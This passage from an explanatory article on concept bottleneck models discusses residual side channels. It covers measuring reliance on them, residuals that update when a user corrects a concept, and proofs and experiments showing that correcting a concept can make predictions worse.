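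They then added a penalty during training for differences between the two runs. In a linear model on CelebA, this lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting whether a person is young belonged to unnamed variables. With it, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Much of the original reliance on the side channel was therefore unnecessary, and searching for missing concepts would have meant looking for information the task hardly needed.

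On the addition task, linear models could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. These models decide separately whether each possible total is correct. No weighted sum of the digit concepts is high for every pair that adds up to 9 and low for every other pair, so the side channel must supply combinations of digits. More flexible classifiers achieved high accuracy from the concepts alone. A residual can therefore arise because the classifier is too simple, and then no new word describes what is missing.

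Debot and Marra also tested a version of Res-CBM's two-pass training, in which the model first learns to predict from the concepts and the side channel then learns to correct the remaining errors. This raised SIS only slightly on CelebA, so the side channel can still change many predictions even when the model first learns as much as it can from the concepts.

SIS counts every named concept as interpretable, so a model could get a perfect score even if all its residual directions were named wrongly. Concept scores that leak information could also inflate SIS, and Debot and Marra use hard concepts to reduce this risk.

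Removing the residual can hurt accuracy outside image classification. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested this while designing Steerling-8B, a language model that represents text through more than 33,000 named concepts and many unnamed ones. In a smaller test model, dropping the residual lowered accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, so they kept the residual.

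### A residual that responds to corrections

If a model must keep a residual, users may at least want the residual to change when they correct a known concept, as it does in the Residual Stochastic CBM of Marcou and colleagues.

For each image, the model predicts an average value for every concept and residual variable, along with a covariance matrix that describes how they vary together. When a user corrects one concept, each residual variable r changes by

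change in r = (covariance of r with the concept / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

Suppose the model puts "red" at −1 on its internal scale and the correction raises it to 3. If the variance of "red" is 4 and its covariance with a residual variable is 2, the residual variable rises by half as much, from −0.5 to 1.5. The sigmoid function turns these values into probabilities, so the chance that the residual variable is "on" increases from 38% to 82%. If the covariance is zero, the residual variable does not change.

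Marcou and colleagues removed most of the concepts from two datasets to create a gap. They kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes and nine of the 85 attributes in a dataset of 50 animal classes. The table shows percentage accuracy before any corrections.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with hard concepts | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM without a residual | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8 | 91.9 |
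| Residual Stochastic CBM | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 84.9 | 76.2 |

The residual added about 19 points on the birds and 23 on the animals, but the last row suggests that it helps for different reasons. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts reaches only 76.2%, so the residual must supply information that these concepts lack. With the true values of the 22 bird concepts, the classifier would reach 84.9%. Much of the shortfall on the birds comes from errors in predicting the listed concepts, and the residual may partly compensate for those errors.

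Corrections also worked well on the birds. Replacing all 22 concepts with their true values raised accuracy above 90%, which is more than the true concepts achieve alone, so the residual still contributed. However, the labels in this experiment describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A correction can supply an attribute that is not visible in the image, so a user who only has the photograph might achieve lower accuracy.

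The training objective matters as much as the covariance. Marcou and colleagues add a loss that penalises wrong predictions after all the concepts have been corrected. When they increased the residual from 20 variables to 500 without this loss, correcting concepts had almost no effect on accuracy, because the classifier relied on the residual. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 variables. They did not test a model trained with this loss whose residual stays fixed during corrections, so their comparisons do not show how much updating the residual contributes.

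The method depends on the model learning useful covariances. A concept and a residual variable may rise and fall together across images, but if the model predicts no covariance between them for a given image, correcting the concept does not change the residual variable. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables, so a long concept list requires a lot of memory and computation.

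### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary when the concept list is incomplete, and that it can be benign if the model stays accurate and responds properly to corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage. The residual must contain all the information about the class that the concepts lack, and information about each known concept must stay in its own score.

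They prove that correcting a concept can increase error even when the model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. In their construction, the concept is wrong with a small probability p, and correcting it while the residual stays fixed increases the average squared error by at least n·p, where n can be any positive number. This increase has no upper limit because the outcome is a number that can be arbitrarily large. In classification, the loss of accuracy is limited, but correcting a concept to its true value can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

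A photograph of a rose taken from above may barely show its thorns. Suppose the model scores "thorns" at 0, and its residual adds 1 to the total for "rose" and 0.5 to the total for "bramble". The model correctly predicts "rose". The weight of "thorns" is 2 for "rose" and 3 for "bramble", so if a user corrects "thorns" to 1, the totals become 3 for "rose" and 3.5 for "bramble", and the model wrongly predicts "bramble". This happens because the residual had compensated for the missed thorns and stays the same after the correction.

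In practice, users rarely correct every concept, so the effect of correcting one or two matters more than that of correcting them all. Verghese and colleagues found that training for accuracy after a full correction makes full corrections less harmful but does not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They added a penalty for any increase in error as the concepts are corrected step by step. Combining the two objectives substantially reduced how often corrections did harm and how much harm they did, with little or no loss of accuracy.

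These results are relevant to Residual Stochastic CBMs because their extra loss also covers only full corrections. The proof assumes a fixed residual, so it does not show that the updated residual has the same problem. In the experiments by Marcou and colleagues, even a few corrections helped on average on the bird images, but they may have made the predictions for some images worse.

### Naming, measuring or correcting

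Naming the residual, for example as "tree", can tell a user what the model relies on and where it may fail. If the text vectors of the names replace the learned vectors, the finished model predicts only through named concepts. But a name may be wrong, and a wrong name hides the gap it was meant to fill. Naming is most worthwhile when the candidate bank is likely to contain the right words and someone can check the result.

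Measuring reliance on the side channel requires no candidate words and works even if the missing information has no name. It can also be done image by image, so a hospital could show the concept-based explanation when both runs agree and mark the prediction as unexplained when they differ. However, the measurement does not show what the side channel contains, and penalizing the channel's use lowers accuracy when the concepts are insufficient.

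A correctable residual suits settings where an expert reviews each case and wants to keep the full model's accuracy. A doctor who sees that the model has misread one clinical sign can correct that reading without knowing what the residual represents. But the doctor cannot correct a mistake in the residual, because its variables have no stated meaning. Training such a model also requires reliable labels for the known concepts.

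A developer can combine these approaches, starting by measuring how often the side channel changes the prediction. If it does so for only 2% of images, even perfect names for it would explain few decisions, but at 30% they could explain many more. The developer can then repeat the measurement with the text vectors of the new names counted as concepts, and again with nonsense strings in place of the names. Comparing the two results would show how much of the drop in reliance on the side channel is due to the words themselves.
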